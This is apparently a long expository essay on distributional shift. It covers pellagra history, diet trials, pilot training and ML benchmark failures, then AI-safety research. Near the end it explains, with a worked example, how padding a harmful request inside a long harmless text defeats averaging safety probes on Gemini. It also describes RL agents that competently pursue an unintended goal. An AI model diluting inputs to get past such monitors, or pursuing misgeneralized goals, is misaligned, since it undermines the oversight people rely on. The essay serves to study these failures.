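Most American doctors in 1914 thought that pellagra was an infection. *Prevalence of Pellagra* (1914) summarises reports from one mill district that people seemed to get the disease mainly from being close to existing cases. But people who live close together also tend to eat the same food. A commission surveyed the mill districts house by house and concluded that diet was not involved, although the cornmeal figures above come from its own survey.

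That year, the US Surgeon General put Joseph Goldberger, a doctor in the Public Health Service, in charge of the investigation. Goldberger noticed that inmates of asylums and orphanages got pellagra but the staff never did, which would be strange for an infection. He arranged for two orphanages in Mississippi and two wards of a Georgia asylum to serve more milk, eggs, beans and peas, and asked the orphanages not to change their poor hygiene. Alfredo Morabia describes the results in a 2006 commentary for the James Lind Library.

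| Place | Former patients followed for about a year | Relapses on the new diet | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| First orphanage | 67 | 0 | About 33 expected |
| Second orphanage | 105 | 1 | About 52 expected |
| Asylum wards | 72 | 0 | 15 of 32 patients on other wards relapsed |

The expected numbers are based on a 50% relapse rate among the children, which was cautious because similar institutions had rates of 58% to 75%. None of the 168 children without a history of pellagra developed it either. One weakness Morabia notes is that Goldberger had not planned the comparison group at the asylum. Another is that the new diet also contained less corn, so the results could not rule out the popular theory that spoiled corn was poisoning people.

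After the study, the asylum went back to its old diet and 40% of the participants there developed pellagra. (Frank places this relapse at an orphanage.) The relapse is strong evidence that something in the diet was responsible, but it doesn't show whether the cause was a missing nutrient or a poison in the corn.

Goldberger then tried to cause pellagra in healthy prisoners at a Mississippi prison farm, where the governor had promised pardons to volunteers. In the experiment, described in Goldberger and Wheeler's *Experimental Pellagra in the Human Subject Brought About by a Restricted Diet*, eleven men ate as much cornbread, grits, rice, sweet potato, cabbage and syrup as they needed, but no meat, milk, eggs, beans or peas. According to *Public Health Service Discovers Cause and Cure of Pellagra* (1915), six of them developed the disease, and none of the 20 prisoners observed for comparison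 did. If diet made no difference, all six cases would fall among the eleven volunteers about once in 1,600 times. This figure is only a guide, because nobody assigned the men to the groups at random.

The rash appeared about five months after the diet began. An animal can learn to avoid a food that makes it sick within hours, but a food that people have eaten every day for months is much harder to blame, especially if their neighbours eat it too and many of them are still well.

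### Twenty-eight years from evidence to remedy

*Scintillations from the Pellagra Symposium* (1915) records that doctors at a medical meeting that year did not accept diet as a proven cure for pellagra. One of Goldberger's colleagues read out the diet that had produced the disease and pointed out that almost every poor person in the South ate the same way. Frank writes that influential Southerners preferred to believe an infection was the cause, because a dietary cause reflected badly on conditions in the cotton industry.

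Pellagra peaked in 1928, with about 230,000 cases and more than 7,000 deaths that year. In 1937, the biochemist Conrad Elvehjem identified niacin as the missing nutrient. *Balancing NAD+ deficits with nicotinamide riboside* describes how his team purified liver extracts until they found the substance that cured a similar disease in dogs. Between 1942 and 1949, 28 states passed laws requiring producers to add nutrients to staple foods. South Carolina's law covered bread and flour at first, and the state extended it to cornmeal in 1943, 28 years after the prison experiment. By the 1950s, pellagra had almost disappeared from the United States.

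In the notation of the first section, $t_n$ was about nine years, from the first outbreak to Goldberger's results, and $t_c$ was roughly three times as long. Goldberger's remedy worked, but poor families couldn't afford much meat or milk. Adding niacin to cornmeal let them keep their diet and required no decision from them.

A similar disaster had already happened in Asia, where new mills began to remove the germ from rice in the 1880s and many people developed beriberi, a disease caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1). The biochemist Casimir Funk pointed out the similarity to pellagra during the American epidemic, but Frank says Funk was ignored. Goldberger also had beriberi in mind when he began to suspect that diet caused pellagra.

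### Nardoo and the Burke and Wills expedition

In 1861, the explorers Robert O'Hara Burke, William Wills and John King were stranded at Cooper Creek in central Australia. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern whose spore cases can be ground into flour. The explorers later gathered and ground nardoo themselves. It filled their stomachs, but they kept getting weaker. Burke and Wills died around the end of June. King went to live with the Yandruwandha and was still alive when a rescue party arrived in September.

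Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys thiamine. Earl and McCleary (1994), in *Mystery of the poisoned expedition*, argued that the explorers had not prepared the plant as the Yandruwandha did, and that beriberi killed them. This is plausible but unproven, because the men were also cold, exhausted and badly underfed, and no medical examination established what killed them. King's survival doesn't settle the matter, because the Yandruwandha gave him other food as well as properly prepared nardoo.

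### What a claim of evolutionary mismatch needs

An evolutionary mismatch is harm from a trait that suited an earlier environment but not the present one. Such claims are easy to make up, so Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, argue that a good one must name a population and a trait, describe both the environment in which the trait evolved and the new one, and give evidence that the trait does harm there. The harm can be to health or welfare, even if it doesn't reduce the number of offspring. A stronger case also shows that the trait is heritable and explains how it causes the harm.

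Their model case is the attraction of water insects to solar panels. Experimenters measured the polarised light from the panels and let the insects choose between surfaces. Because they knew which cue misled the insects, they could try adding white borders, which made the panels 10 to 26 times less attractive.

Lloyd and colleagues also allow for cultural mismatch, in which people learn the trait from each other. Pellagra in Europe fits this well. The trait was cooking grain without lime, the old environment contained wheat and other familiar cereals, and the new one contained maize.

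A mismatch can be hard to distinguish from ordinary damage. Near the end of the Second World War, a famine in the occupied Netherlands lasted seven months. People who were in the womb at the time went on to have more diet-related disease than those born earlier or later. Hunger may have damaged their development, or their bodies may have prepared for a lifetime of scarce food, which would have worked well in an environment where hunger before birth predicted hunger later. Only the second explanation implies that they would have been healthier if food had stayed scarce.

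### Ultra-processed food

Ultra-processed foods are industrial products such as soft drinks, packaged snacks and many ready meals. A common mismatch claim is that people evolved to like fat and sugar when both were scarce, and now eat too much of them because both are cheap and plentiful. The trait and the past and present environments are clear enough, so the claim depends on evidence that the liking for fat and sugar causes harm today.

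In the best-known experiment, reported in *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain* (Hall et al., 2019), twenty adults lived in a research hospital for four weeks. They could eat as much as they liked of an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for the other two, in random order. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* explains that the meals offered matched in total calories, sugar, fibre and salt, and that participants rated the two diets as equally pleasant and familiar.

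*Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes* reports that participants ate 508 kcal more a day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kg on that diet and lost 0.9 kg on the other. Everyone ate both diets and staff measured the food closely, so this is good evidence that the diet changed how much people ate.

Later trials give a less uniform picture:

- **UPDATE (2025).** *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* gave 55 adults in England two diets for eight weeks each. Both followed official British advice on healthy eating. Participants lost 2.06% of their weight on minimally processed food and 1.05% on ultra-processed food, or about 1.9 kg and 0.9 kg for someone who weighs 90 kg.
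- **Preston and colleagues (2025).** In this trial of 43 men who lived at home, energy intake did not differ significantly between the diets, according to *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*. The men lost weight on the minimally processed diet and stayed about the same on the other. Nobody checked objectively whether they ate only the food provided.
- **A small Japanese trial.** Nine men ate about 814 kcal a day more on ultra-processed food. But they knew which diet they were on, and the diets differed a lot in fibre, as *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* points out.

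The UPDATE result fits poorly with the simplest version of the mismatch claim, because people lost weight even on ultra-processed food. Before the trial, they got at least half of their calories from such food, so a better selection of it may have helped them. They still lost more weight on minimally processed food, but the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.87 percentage points.

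The longest of these trials lasted eight weeks, according to the 2026 review *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*. Trials this short can measure changes in appetite and weight, but not whether people develop heart disease twenty years later.

### Is evolved taste the cause?

The trials changed the food but not the participants' evolved tastes. Testing directly whether those tastes cause overeating would require people without them, and Lloyd and colleagues note that nobody can create a human being who doesn't like sugar and fat. Other explanations also fit the results.

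One is energy density, the number of calories in each gram of food. Hall and colleagues matched the two diets for energy density with drinks included, but participants chose what to eat from each meal. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* reanalyses these choices. On the unprocessed diet, people chose a lot of fruit and vegetables. Their meals weighed 57% more than the ultra-processed meals but averaged 719 kcal instead of 830, or about 1.1 kcal per gram compared with 2.0. People who eat until their stomachs are full would take in more calories from the denser food, however much they like sugar.

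People may also eat more on ultra-processed diets because the food is often soft, and they can swallow a lot of it quickly before they feel full. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, gave 41 people two ultra-processed diets for 14 days each. The diets differed in texture, so people ate one faster than the other, which affected their calorie intake throughout. Both diets were ultra-processed, so that category can't explain the difference in intake.

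People may also eat until they have had enough protein. In the trial by Hall and colleagues, participants ate about the same amount of protein on both diets, and nearly all the extra calories came from carbohydrates and fat.

Some of these explanations are compatible with an evolutionary mismatch, but in a trait other than the taste for sugar and fat. If soft food is the problem, for example, the mismatched trait might be the delay before people feel full. The remedy would also differ, since a manufacturer could make food chewier without making it less tasty. The trials give good evidence that some modern diets make people eat more, but much weaker evidence that an evolved taste for sugar and fat is the reason.

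### Pilots who expect the emergency

Experts can also fail outside the conditions in which they practised, even when they know the right response. Airline pilots regularly train for emergencies in simulators, but they often know which emergency is coming, so they practise carrying out the response much more than recognising when they need it.

*The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013) tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that all airline pilots have to train for: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure during take-off. (In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle, and the pilot has to lower the nose.) Each pilot faced the emergencies both in the familiar form used in training and unexpectedly.

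When the emergencies came in the familiar form, the pilots responded appropriately and in much the same way. When the same emergencies came as a surprise, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely from pilot to pilot. This is a covariate shift, because the circumstances changed but the correct response did not. The pilots had shown they could perform the drills, so lack of skill at the controls is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

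A simulator may understate the problem, since pilots in an experiment probably expect something to go wrong. But an inappropriate response doesn't always cause a crash, so the study can't show how often surprise leads to accidents.

The failures have at least two possible causes. Pilots may lack practice at recognising an emergency, or surprise may make it hard for them to think. If lack of practice is part of the problem, less predictable training should help. Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*. Ten pilots practised responding to control problems in varied, unpredictable scenarios, while another ten practised the same responses in a predictable way. All 20 then faced a surprise problem in which they had to apply their training to a new situation, and the pilots with the varied training did better.

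This suggests that training can prepare people for situations that differ from the ones they practised. But ten pilots per group is too few to estimate the size of the benefit precisely. Suppose eight of ten pilots in one group solved a problem and four of ten in the other did. If the two kinds of training were equally good, a gap at least that large in favour of the first group would occur by chance about one time in twelve. The study also doesn't show how long the benefit lasts, or whether it extends to emergencies of a completely different kind.

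### Learning before it is too late

People can adapt much faster through culture and reasoning than through evolution. Goldberger needed about a year to show that a better diet prevented pellagra, far too little time for people to evolve a lower need for niacin. He did this by comparing groups who ate differently, which no single patient could have done from their own experience. Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evolution of the polycrisis* that the idea of an evolutionary trap has to change for humans because people can anticipate harm. Their model still includes a "masking" phase before a harmful practice becomes hard to abandon. They developed the model in expert workshops and have not tested it by experiment.

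Reasoning helps only if people can identify the cause of harm while there is still time to act. With pellagra, there was time, but a five-month delay hid the cause. In an aircraft, the signs may be there from the start, but the crew has very little time to make sense of them.

In June 2009, the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 iced over above the Atlantic and the autopilot switched off. One pilot pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators concluded that the crew never understood they were in a stall, despite a stall warning. They recommended that airlines train pilots to fly by hand and recover from stalls at high altitude, so that other crews could learn from the accident before they faced the same problem.

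## Benchmark experiments on trained models

A trained model usually learns nothing from a test, so researchers can give it thousands of unfamiliar inputs and count its mistakes. They can surprise a pilot in a simulator only a few times, because after one surprise emergency the pilot will expect another. Researchers train a model on one distribution, then compare its accuracy on new examples from that distribution with its accuracy on examples from a different one. A benchmark is a fixed set of such examples, with known answers, that different teams can use to compare their models.

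When a model's accuracy drops on data from a new setting, part of the drop may occur because the new data are harder, even for a model trained on similar data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Suppose a model trained on photographs from Europe finds 65% of the heads in new European photographs but only 50% in North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in North America, even a model trained there might find only 60%. The shift would then account for ten of the fifteen points, and harder photographs for the other five. A better way to measure the effect of the shift is to compare the two models on the same North American photographs.

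This kind of comparison can also rule out a shift as the cause of poor performance. Koh and colleagues used records of police stops in New York to test how well a model could predict whether a person suspected of carrying a weapon had one. Its performance differed widely between racial groups and between locations. Training models specifically on the groups with the worst results didn't help, so the researchers suspected that the data for those groups was noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

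### New photographs of the same objects

ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, was for years the main test of image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set of 10,000 photographs by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs with similar upload dates from the same photo-sharing website and gave paid workers the original instructions for checking the labels. Accuracy was still 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test set, with the best model falling from 83% to 72%.

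Chance could explain only about one percentage point of the drop in accuracy. The newest models lost slightly less than older ones, which is evidence against the suspicion that researchers had spent a decade tuning their models to the old test set, since that should have made the newest models lose the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest photographs from their pool, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the old test set. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), they had already found drops of 4% to 10% on a smaller collection of images.

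Unlike Recht and colleagues, who tried to avoid a shift, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) created one on purpose. For their test set, ObjectNet, they paid people to photograph household objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that ObjectNet shares 113 categories with ImageNet, and that accuracy was about 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet.

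Some of this drop has another cause. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) points out that many of the photographs show several objects, although the models were built to name only one. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) estimates that isolating the right object would recover at most 30 points, leaving a gap of at least 15. Clutter is a flaw in a test meant to measure only recognition, but a household robot would also have to deal with it.

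### A tumour classifier at a new hospital

WILDS consists of ten datasets from practical applications. In one, a network looks for breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Koh and colleagues took 50 microscope slides of stained tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals, and cut them into small square patches. Pathologists had marked the tumours on every slide, so the correct answer for each patch was known. Guessing would give 50% accuracy because half of the patches contained tumour tissue.

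The network learned from about 302,000 patches from three of the hospitals. It then classified other patches from the same slides with 93.2% accuracy, averaged over ten training runs. On 85,000 patches from the fifth hospital, whose slides looked the most distinctive, it reached 70.3%. It had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. (The first figure may be flattering, since patches from one slide resemble each other.)

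When the researchers moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training data, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. This small amount of labelled data recovered much of the lost accuracy, so harder slides alone did not explain the drop.

Three general methods for making models robust to shift didn't help, and scored between 59.5% and 68.4%. Methods designed for this particular problem do better. Hospitals differ mainly in how they stain tissue, so engineers have randomly varied the colours of the training images, which closed the gap on a similar dataset. This worked because they knew that the exact colour doesn't matter to the diagnosis, which is the kind of knowledge about what two domains share that the impossibility theorems require.

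Performance also dropped sharply on some other WILDS tasks. Each task has its own measure, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | What changes | Comparison score | Score after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the animal in a wildlife photograph | Camera location | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Classify land use from satellite images | Year, and worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Predict a reviewer's star rating | New reviewers, scored near the bottom of the range | 71.9 | 53.8 |
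| Complete a line of code | Software project | 75.4 | 67.9 |

For the WILDS benchmark, Koh and colleagues kept only shifts that caused a large drop in performance. They also tested other shifts that occur in practice, such as product reviews from new categories and driving scenes from new locations, but left them out because performance barely fell. WILDS therefore can't be used to estimate how often shifts do harm.

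### Shortcut learning

A model has learned a shortcut when it relies on a feature that predicts the right answer only in the training data. Suppose 95% of the cows in a set of training photographs stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. A classifier that uses only the background gets 95% right. One that uses the animal's shape gets 93% right, because some of the animals are partly hidden. Training selects for accuracy, so it favours the background classifier. In a zoo where both animals stand on either surface equally often, the background classifier gets 50% right and the shape classifier still gets 93%.

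Similar patterns are common in real image collections. *PeRFception* (2022) notes that most photographs of sofas show living rooms, and that motorcycles usually appear near a road or garage. The paper maps which parts of a picture influenced a classifier, and in many outdoor scenes the classifier relied on the background. A classifier trained on pictures with varied backgrounds focused on the object.

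The shortcuts a model learns can be hard to spot. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023) describes a program, studied by DeGrave and colleagues, that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The X-rays of infected patients came from one public collection and those of uninfected patients from another. The program learned to tell the collections apart, partly by the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. It did very well in testing because the test images came from the same two collections.

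Vandenburgh uses the example of a stopped clock to explain why a hospital should care how a program works, even if the program is usually right. Someone who looks at the clock at the right moment gets the correct time, but could easily have been wrong. Similarly, the X-ray program might have given a different answer if the patient had sat differently. Its test accuracy is a reliable guide only while its shortcut keeps working, and the hospital doesn't know what the shortcut is.

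Engineers who know about a shortcut can counteract it. In the WILDS task of flagging toxic comments, a classifier can learn to associate toxicity with any mention of certain demographic groups. The classifier scored 92.2% on average but only 56.0% on its worst group of comments. Training it to minimise error on the worst group raised the worst-group score to 70.0%, but this required someone to decide in advance which groups to check.

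### Underspecification

The same training process can also produce models that perform about equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently after a shift. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained sets of networks on the same data with the same procedure, varying only the random numbers used in training. The networks had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but their results differed much more on stress tests, such as pixelated photographs or retinal images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

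D'Amour and colleagues found that networks engineers might really use can have the same problem as the scoring rules that disagreed about the coffee robot's vase. A team that trains one network and tests it in the usual way cannot tell whether it will handle unfamiliar inputs well.

The WILDS results suggest that a distributional shift does not always make scores vary much more between training runs. Excluding two tasks with small test groups, the standard deviation between runs was 2.6 points after a shift and 2.0 points before it. Koh and colleagues think the difference may be small because they trained on several domains and chose between models using data from another domain.

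The tumour classifier was less stable, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points in its accuracy at the fifth hospital. If the results followed a bell curve, about one run in six would score below 64%. Some runs did well at both old and new hospitals, but the researchers couldn't reliably identify them without labelled slides from the fifth hospital.

### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on the old ImageNet photographs predicted its accuracy on the new ones well. In percentage points, the relation was roughly

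$$a_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,a_{\text{old}} - 20.2.$$

A model with 70% accuracy on the old photographs would get about 57.5% on the new ones, and a model with 80% would get about 68.6%. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues found the same pattern for many other shifts and hundreds of models. When they plotted accuracy on the unfamiliar test against accuracy on the familiar one, using suitably scaled axes, the models lay close to a straight line, including on the WILDS tasks with satellite images and wildlife photographs. This helps engineers, because improving a model's accuracy on the familiar test then also improves it on the unfamiliar one. But most of the models they tested coped with the shift no better than their ordinary accuracy would predict.

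The relation doesn't always hold. Miller and colleagues found only a weak one for the tumour classifier and for some kinds of image noise. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports cases where it reverses. Shortcuts can cause such a reversal. In the example of the cows and camels, switching from shape to background raises ordinary accuracy by two points and lowers accuracy in the zoo by 43, so anyone who chose between the two classifiers by ordinary test scores would pick the one that does much worse in the zoo.

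### Gradual decline or sudden collapse?

The straight line compares many models under one shift, so it isn't evidence that any one model declines gracefully as a shift grows. Guérin and colleagues tested this more directly by brightening pictures step by step. Accuracy fell at every step, though the drop from the second brightness level to the third was a steep 25 points.

A smooth decline in average accuracy can also hide sudden failures. Suppose a model recognises each of 100 pictures perfectly up to some brightness and not at all beyond it, and this limit differs from picture to picture. As brightness increases, average accuracy falls gradually, even though the model fails abruptly on each picture. If the pictures were X-rays, a patient whose X-ray was just past its limit would still get a wrong diagnosis.

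Two shifts together can also cause a failure that neither causes alone, so testing each separately can miss it. In the satellite task, the model did about equally well in all regions on images from the same years as the training data, but its performance differed between regions on images from later years. Koh and colleagues saw something similar in a task that estimates poverty from satellite images, but not in the product review task.

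### Does confidence fall with accuracy?

A wrong answer does less harm if the model reports low confidence in it. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if it gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence each, about 900 should be correct. If a shift reduces this to 600 and the model still reports 90% confidence, its users have no warning of the extra errors.

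In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on images with noise, blur and other distortions at five levels of severity. As the distortions grew stronger, accuracy fell and calibration got worse. Dividing the models' output scores by a constant chosen on undistorted images improved calibration on such images but helped much less on distorted ones.

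Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, performed best overall. Underspecification is useful here because networks that agree on familiar inputs may disagree on unfamiliar ones. If three of five networks assign a 95% probability to a patch containing a tumour and the other two assign 5%, the average is 59%. About five networks gave much of the benefit, but even ensembles became less reliable as the distortions grew. They also offer no protection when all the networks have learned the same shortcut.

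*Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2024) found a more encouraging pattern. As inputs became less like the training data, networks' predictions often drifted towards a constant, the one that would do best in training if a model had to ignore its inputs. With ten equally common classes, that constant is a 10% probability for each class.

One possible explanation for this drift in confidence is that unfamiliar inputs activate a network's internal features more weakly. Suppose the gap between the scores of two classes is four times the strength of a feature. When the feature has a strength of 1, the gap is 4 and the network is 98% confident. If an unfamiliar picture activates the feature at a strength of only 0.25, the gap is 1 and confidence falls to 73%. If the feature didn't respond at all, confidence would be 50%.

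This result and Hein and colleagues' proof of high confidence far from the training data can both be true of the same network, because they concern different inputs. In the proof, the input grows without limit, which makes the network's internal response grow too. Kang and colleagues mostly studied distorted or unusual images, whose pixel values stay within the normal range and to which the learned features tend to respond weakly.

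The drift is also compatible with Ovadia and colleagues' results. If a distortion lowers a network's accuracy from 93% to 45% and its confidence from 94% to 70%, the network has become more cautious but also more overconfident, because the gap between its confidence and its accuracy has grown from 1 to 25 percentage points. For the network to be safe, its confidence has to fall as fast as its accuracy.

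The constant is not always cautious, either. If 98% of the patients in the training data were healthy, a network that drifts towards the constant will call an unfamiliar patient healthy with 98% confidence. Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the training objective so that the constant becomes a safe action. Suppose a right answer among ten equally common classes earns one point, a wrong answer loses four and declining to answer scores zero. Always giving the same answer would lose 3.5 points on average, so a model that ignored its inputs would score best by declining. A network trained to predict these rewards should then tend to decline on unfamiliar inputs. This depends on the network drifting towards the constant, which Kang and colleagues present as a tendency, not a guarantee.

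### What broad training repaired

Many of these experiments used networks trained on a single collection of images. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet and compared it with a standard network trained on ImageNet. Both scored 76.2% on the original ImageNet test. On ObjectNet, CLIP scored 72.3% and the standard network 32.6%, and on sketches they scored 60.2% and 25.2%. CLIP was far above the trend that linked other models' scores on the original test to their scores on unfamiliar images.

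CLIP may have done better because it hadn't trained on ImageNet and so hadn't learned that dataset's shortcuts. The internet also contains many sketches and badly framed photographs, so these inputs may have been more familiar to it. Under either explanation, CLIP could still fail on views that are rare online, such as the back of a television. *Objaverse* (2022) tested CLIP models on computer-generated pictures of objects from random angles and found the models strongly overfitted to the standard views.

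Language models have a similar weakness. Lin and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which the models struggled with slightly altered versions of familiar questions, which suggests that some of their success came from memory.

Foundation models are also harder to test properly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that developers often don't disclose what their models were trained on, so an outsider can't be sure that a test input is unfamiliar. Training also has several stages, and a request may resemble the general text of the first stage but none of the later examples of how to follow instructions.

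Wang and colleagues argue that retraining on the available data cannot fix some failures, such as wrong answers to questions about events that happened after training. For these questions, the model needs to look up the answer or say that it doesn't know. This argument is about what is possible, and it doesn't show that current systems recognise when they need to look something up.

### Text detectors on unfamiliar writing

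Detectors of machine-written text show what can still go wrong when a pretrained model is adapted to a narrow task. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model pretrained on a large amount of text, to tell human from machine writing. On familiar kinds of text, it matched or beat most of the specialised detectors they compared it with.

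The researchers then trained the detector on nine kinds of writing and tested it on a tenth, repeating this for all ten. Its verdicts were near-certain for 99.4% of the 10,000 test texts instead of drifting towards a cautious constant, but only 69% of those near-certain verdicts were right. Almost all the errors were human texts mistaken for machine-written ones. The detector was at least 95% sure that a machine had written 3,019 of the 5,000 human texts.

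The harm would be greater in a school where few pupils cheat. If machines wrote 50 of 1,000 essays and the detector performed as it did in this test, it would flag about 49 of them, along with about 570 essays that pupils wrote themselves. Only about 8% of the flagged essays would be machine-written.

A common summary score, which measures how often a machine-written text scores higher than a human one, reflected little of this problem. It fell only from 0.98 to 0.93 because the detector still ranked the texts fairly well, even though its scores for human writing had moved too high. A stricter threshold would help, but setting it requires human texts from the new domain. With a threshold that falsely accused 1% of human writers, the detector caught 59% of machine texts on average, compared with 80% on familiar writing.

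Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of shift. A RoBERTa detector classified a set of academic texts as human, machine or mixed writing with 93.7% accuracy. Its accuracy was 92.7% on text from unfamiliar language models, but fell to 72.7% on essays from an English-language exam. Extra training on examples of such essays raised its accuracy on them to 91.5%.

Adapting the detector also helped with much smaller samples. In the test with ten kinds of writing, Shen and colleagues adapted it using ten human and ten machine texts from the new domain, then combined its outputs with those of the original detector. This raised the share of machine texts caught from 59% to 69% and improved results in nine of the ten domains.

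### Longer inputs to Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a simpler shift, in input length. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Running a probe takes very little extra compute because the model computes these activations anyway. But probes trained on short inputs generalised poorly to long ones.

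Length alone can defeat a probe that averages its score over all the words. Suppose harmful words score 4, harmless ones score −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. A request of 100 words, half of them harmful, averages 1.5. If the same 50 harmful words appear in an otherwise harmless document of 10,000 words, the average is about −0.98 and the probe raises no alarm.

Kramár and colleagues got better results with probes that use the highest score instead of an average. Training on long inputs was also possible but cost more than ten times as much. They found that performing well across several shifts required both a better probe design and more varied training data. The probes' starting values also affected the results, as in the work on underspecification, so the researchers recommend training many probes and picking the best. Google now uses such probes in Gemini,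 but attackers who adapt their requests can still get past them.

### Time, consequences and missing shifts

None of these benchmarks measures adaptation time. One labelled slide restored much of the classifier's lost performance at the fifth hospital, but the protection for patients depends on whether the hospital labels that slide before it starts to rely on the classifier. The benchmark gives both cases the same score. The benchmarks also don't account for whether a doctor has time to check the answer.

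Accuracy also counts all errors equally. A missed tumour usually does more harm than a false alarm, while a wrong label on a wildlife photograph does little harm. Most benchmark tasks end with a single answer, whereas an agent's actions affect the inputs it receives next, and the agent may competently pursue the wrong goal.

The hardest shifts to test for are those that benchmark designers don't anticipate. Recht and colleagues tried to reproduce ImageNet exactly, but small differences in how workers selected the photographs still lowered the models' accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

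Even a test at a new site can give a misleading estimate of a model's accuracy elsewhere. Koh and colleagues used the fourth hospital to choose between versions of the tumour classifier, which averaged 84.9% accuracy there but only 70.3% at the next hospital.

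## Experiments on agents and language models in new settings

When an image classifier fails on an unfamiliar picture, the only result is a wrong label. An agent, a program that takes a series of actions, can lose its skill in a new setting and bump into walls, but it can also keep its skill and use it to reach the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "goal misgeneralization" for this second failure, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal.

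"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" suggests that an agent that stays skilful in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal might be more dangerous than one that loses its skill. An agent that has lost its skill can only cause accidents, while a skilful agent with the wrong goal can bring about bad outcomes that a clumsy one would never reach. This failure may also be harder to notice, because purposeful behaviour looks like success to anyone who doesn't check the result.

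### The coin at the end of the level

In the simple video game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward. Every level had a different layout, but the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall.

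For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agents still ran through the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end. In every training level, getting the coin and running to the right had earned the same points, so the reward didn't favor either behavior. The reward rule was correct, since it gave points only for getting the coin.

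The agents might instead have learned to look for the wall. To test this, the researchers built levels with a wall that agents could walk through. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it kept going right.

Each agent also had a critic, a part of the program that estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so an engineer who inspected the critic to identify the agent's goal would have got the wrong answer.

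Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. Out of 10,000 levels, that is 200 where running right may miss the coin. An agent that missed it in all 200 would lose only 0.2 points per level on average. An engineer watching the training score could easily overlook that difference, but it was enough to change what the agents learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could find coins anywhere.

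A little variety in training was not always enough. In a maze where a piece of cheese always lay in the top right corner, agents learned to go to that corner. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a small area around the corner, the agents still relied on location, and stopped only when the area was quite large.

Designers also have to know which features to vary. Agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line were tested with a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and they chose the gem 89% of the time. This was a mistake only if the designer cared about shape rather than colour, and the training reward had never distinguished between the two.

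An agent can also learn a substitute aim that doesn't perfectly match the reward. In another game, agents collected keys and earned points by opening chests, using up one key per chest. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect keys they could never use. Some also tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys they were carrying.

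*CoinRun* (2023), a paper about the same game, reports that an agent can learn the right aim without rewards in the new levels. Its method, ACE, let the agent keep learning in levels where the coin had been moved, without telling it whether it had scored. The agent can learn from these levels that the coin and the right-hand end are different things, but not which of the two the designers wanted, so the method must get that preference from somewhere else, as one would expect from the impossibility theorems.

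### Did the agents have goals?

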